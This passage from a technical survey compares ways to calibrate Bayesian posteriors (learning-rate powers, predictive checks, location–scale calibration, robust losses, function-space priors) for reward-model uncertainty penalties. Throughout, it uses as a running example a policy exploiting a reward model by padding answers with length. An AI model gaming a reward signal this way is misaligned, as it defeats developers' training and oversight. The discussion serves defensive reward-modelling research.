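Suppose the average of 100 observations with variance 1 differs from the true mean by 0.1, and the prior is flat. Raising η from 1/4 to 100 cuts the posterior standard deviation of the mean from 0.2 to 0.01, but changes the expected log loss on a new observation by only about 0.0002, because the noise in that observation is much larger than the uncertainty about the mean. The guard's penalty would shrink by a factor of 20, but the change would be hard to detect by testing predictions. In one of McLatchie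 and colleagues' simulations with few observations, cross-validation mostly chose either η = 0, which ignores the data, or an infinite η, which ignores the uncertainty.

McLatchie and colleagues connect their theorem to the cold posterior effect, but the connection is loose. Under the theorem, changing η hardly matters, whereas cooling raised the accuracy of Wenzel and colleagues' image classifiers by several percentage points. McLatchie and colleagues also say that Bayesian neural networks never meet the theorem's assumptions.

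Even when held-out predictions clearly favor one power η, that power can be wrong for a guard. *Diagnosing model misspecification and performing generalized Bayes' updates via probabilistic classifiers* (Thomas and Corander, 2019) fitted a Gaussian model with an assumed standard deviation of 0.1 to 1,000 observations whose true standard deviation was 3.01. Predictions were best at η ≈ 0.000001, where the posterior standard deviation of the mean is about 3, large enough to make up for the noise missing from the model. But 1,000 observations determine the mean to within about 0.1, and the power that gives this width is 0.0011, more than a thousand times larger. A guard using the power that predicts best would penalize a well-established average about 30 times too heavily.

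Thomas and Corander also trained a classifier to tell real observations from ones simulated by the fitted model. At the best power, the classifier detected no significant difference, so the model passed the check even though it wrongly represented noise as epistemic uncertainty.

Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, tune η differently for prediction and estimation. For prediction, they score each held-out observation separately. For estimation, they score all the held-out observations jointly, as if a single unknown θ had produced them. With enough held-out data, the joint score favors an η whose posterior gives high density to the best-fitting θ. For a single mean with a flat prior, the favored posterior standard deviation equals the size of the actual error, which is 0.1 in the example with 100 observations. This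 is much closer to what a guard needs, but it matches the posterior's width to the error in one dataset, and that error could happen to be small.

Lee and colleagues reply to McLatchie and colleagues that information about η can accumulate in their own setting because the training set stays fixed while the held-out set grows. Their method can also tune η together with other settings of the loss.

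Wu and Martin (2021), in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, explain why raising the likelihood to a power cannot make a wrong model's predictions reliable in large samples. The posterior still concentrates on θ*, which makes the wrong predictions. They instead raise the model's density to a power when predicting, and tune that power so that prediction intervals have the right coverage. This widens the predicted noise but does not increase the epistemic uncertainty that a guard subtracts.

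### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. In *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, Zafar and Nicholls (2024) use this check to choose η for a model of how word meanings change over time. The p-value is the probability that simulated data have a lower log-likelihood than the real data, so a small value means the real data fit the model worse than most simulated data do. They choose the smallest η at which this p-value is at least 10%. This rule improved predictions in every example they studied, and it needs far fewer model fits than SafeBayes or coverage calibration. They call the work exploratory and say it is easy to construct cases where the rule fails.

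*When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (Le, 2026) reports that the check cannot identify the learning rate η from the data in ordinary linear regression. With known noise variance and a flat prior, η does not affect the posterior mean, and the simulated data come from the original model, whose likelihood is not raised to the power η. The p-value is therefore the same for every η. With unknown noise variance and a standard uninformative prior, the p-value depends on η, the number of observations and the number of coefficients, but not on the data themselves, so the choice of η is fixed before any data are collected. It is usually the smallest value on the grid. In Le's simulations, the resulting 90% prediction intervals contained 97% to 99% of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from η = 1.

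Le notes that an informative prior makes the p-value depend on the data again, but says this reflects tension between the prior and the data, not misspecification. The quality-and-length example has such a prior. Suppose λ = 4 and the ratings vary around their average exactly as much as the model predicts. The check then accepts every η above about 0.025. The rule sets η to that value, which discards 97.5% of the evidence even though the model describes the ratings correctly. The guard still accepts padding, with a penalized gain of 0.36t.

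### Location–scale calibration

Because a single η usually cannot match the sandwich covariance, Tamano and Tomo correct each direction separately. They draw samples from a generalized posterior at any η, then shift and stretch them until the covariances match:

calibrated draw = estimate + Ω × (draw − posterior mean).

The matrix Ω stretches the draws where the posterior was too narrow and shrinks them where it was too wide. Because Ω also undoes the effect of η, the developer no longer needs to choose η carefully.

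Their experiment used 200 simulated datasets, each with 100 groups of five related observations, and varied η from 0.01 to 100. As η grew, the coverage of nominal 95% intervals fell from 100% to 10.5% without calibration, but stayed between 96.5% and 97.0% with it. Here η also multiplied the penalty that served as the prior, so it acted like 1/T.

The coverage figures are for the penalized loss's target parameter, about 0.82, not for the coefficient that generated the data, which was 2. The calibrated intervals reliably contained 0.82, but they were only about 0.19 wide, so they fell far short of 2. This is correct for a method that measures sampling error, but a reward model with the same property would report low uncertainty about incorrect rewards.

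The method also requires data that vary in every direction, so applying it to the quality-and-length example would be harmful. Every new set of ratings would change the estimated sum of the weights slightly, but the prior would split that sum evenly every time. The estimated difference between the weights would therefore be the same for every dataset, and its sandwich variance would be zero even though the data contain no information about it. For λ = 0.25, calibration would cut the standard deviation for padding from 1.41t to 0.03t, and the guard would accept padding with a penalized gain of 0.97t.

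### Robust losses

Changing η leaves the posterior concentrating on the same θ*, while a different loss can move it. The log-likelihood is sensitive to rare surprises because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. Jewson reviews many alternatives that limit this effect. One family, which Lee and colleagues use, has an adjustable exponent b. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the judge chose, the loss for that comparison is

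−p^(b−1)/(b − 1) + (p^b + (1 − p)^b)/b.

Apart from a constant, this loss becomes the usual log loss, −log p, as b approaches 1, and equals the squared error (1 − p)² at b = 2. Both losses recover the correct probabilities if the model is right, but they respond very differently to a judgment that contradicts a confident model. In the table, "pull" is how fast the loss falls as the model raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other answer's.

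| Probability the model gave the chosen answer | Log loss | Pull | Squared error | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| 0.01% | 9.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0002 |

Ignoring a surprising judgment helps if it is a mistake, such as a judge clicking the wrong button. But a judge's first objection to an exploit looks the same. Suppose the reward model scores an exploit 9.2 points above a decent answer, and a judge prefers the decent answer. Under the squared error, about 5,000 such objections would pull on the scores as hard as one does under the log loss. Robust losses therefore suit ordinary preference data with occasional labeling errors better than judgments that developers collected specifically to correct reward hacking.

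A robust loss also needs a value for η, since the loss's scale is arbitrary. And it cannot make up for missing data, so in the quality-and-length example the prior would still determine how the guard treats padding.

### Priors on rewards instead of weights

Where data are missing, the remaining option is to change the prior. Adjusting λ changes its scale, but a developer can also change its form by using a function-space prior, which describes plausible rewards directly instead of plausible weights. One example is the Gaussian process with an RBF kernel that D'Angelo and Henning tested on unfamiliar inputs.

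Suppose a developer gives every answer's reward a prior mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, and lets the correlation between two rewards fall with the distance d between the answers as e^(−d²/2). The 1,000 ratings then determine the reward at quality 1 and length 1, but an answer with t extra units of length keeps only part of that information. With such precise data, its reward has approximately

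mean = 2e^(−t²/2),

standard deviation = s √(1 − e^(−t²)).

The table gives the penalized reward of the whole answer, including its original quality and length, for k = 1.

| Extra length | Linear, λ = 4 | Linear, λ = 0.25 | Function-space, s = 0.5 | Function-space, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.92 | 1.94 | 1.91 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 2.61 | 1.58 | 0.79 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 3.89 | 0.75 | −0.48 | −1.98 |

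All four models score ordinary answers similarly. The linear model with λ = 4 rewards padding without limit, while the function-space model does not favor padding at either scale. This advantage comes mainly from the function-space model's mean prediction, which returns to the prior mean away from the data. The linear model's mean prediction keeps rising with whatever features raised the reward in the data.

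The drawback of this protection is that the prior treats all unfamiliar directions alike. An answer with one extra unit of quality would receive the same low reward as one with extra length. The developer also needs a distance that reflects what judges care about, and ordinary distance measured similarity poorly in D'Angelo and Henning's image tests.

The prior mean also matters. If the ratings had averaged −2 instead of 2, predicted rewards that return to a prior mean of zero would make unfamiliar answers look better than familiar ones. With s = 0.5, three units of padding would raise the penalized reward from −2.03 to −0.52. The zero of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary, so a developer should set the prior mean at or below the reward of ordinary answers.

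For a large network, the prior on rewards has to be put in a form usable in training, for instance by comparing the network's outputs with the prior at a chosen set of inputs. The prior then has its intended effect only near those inputs, and a search may find answers far from all of them.

### The repairs side by side

The effects on unseen inputs below are for models that are linear in their parameters, except in the last row.

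| Change | What it can repair | What it needs | Effect on variance at unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold temperature, T < 1 | A posterior that fits familiar data too loosely | Test data like the training data | Shrinks it by the factor T |
| Warm temperature, T > 1 | A posterior that is too narrow everywhere | An estimate of how narrow it is | Multiplies it by T, like a larger k |
| Power η < 1 | Copied or overlapping judgments, or more noise than the model assumes | A count of the overlaps, or coverage calibration | Almost none where data are missing |
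| Power η > 1 | Less noise than the model assumes | Evidence that the labels are clean | Almost none where data are missing |
| Location–scale calibration | Sampling error that the posterior misstates differently in each direction | Data in every direction and a fixed number of parameters | Can remove it where data are missing |
| Robust loss | Occasional wrong labels | A scale for the loss, and a way to keep genuine objections to exploits | None where data are missing |
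| Function-space prior | Unlimited extrapolation from familiar answers | A suitable distance and prior mean | Returns it to the chosen prior variance |
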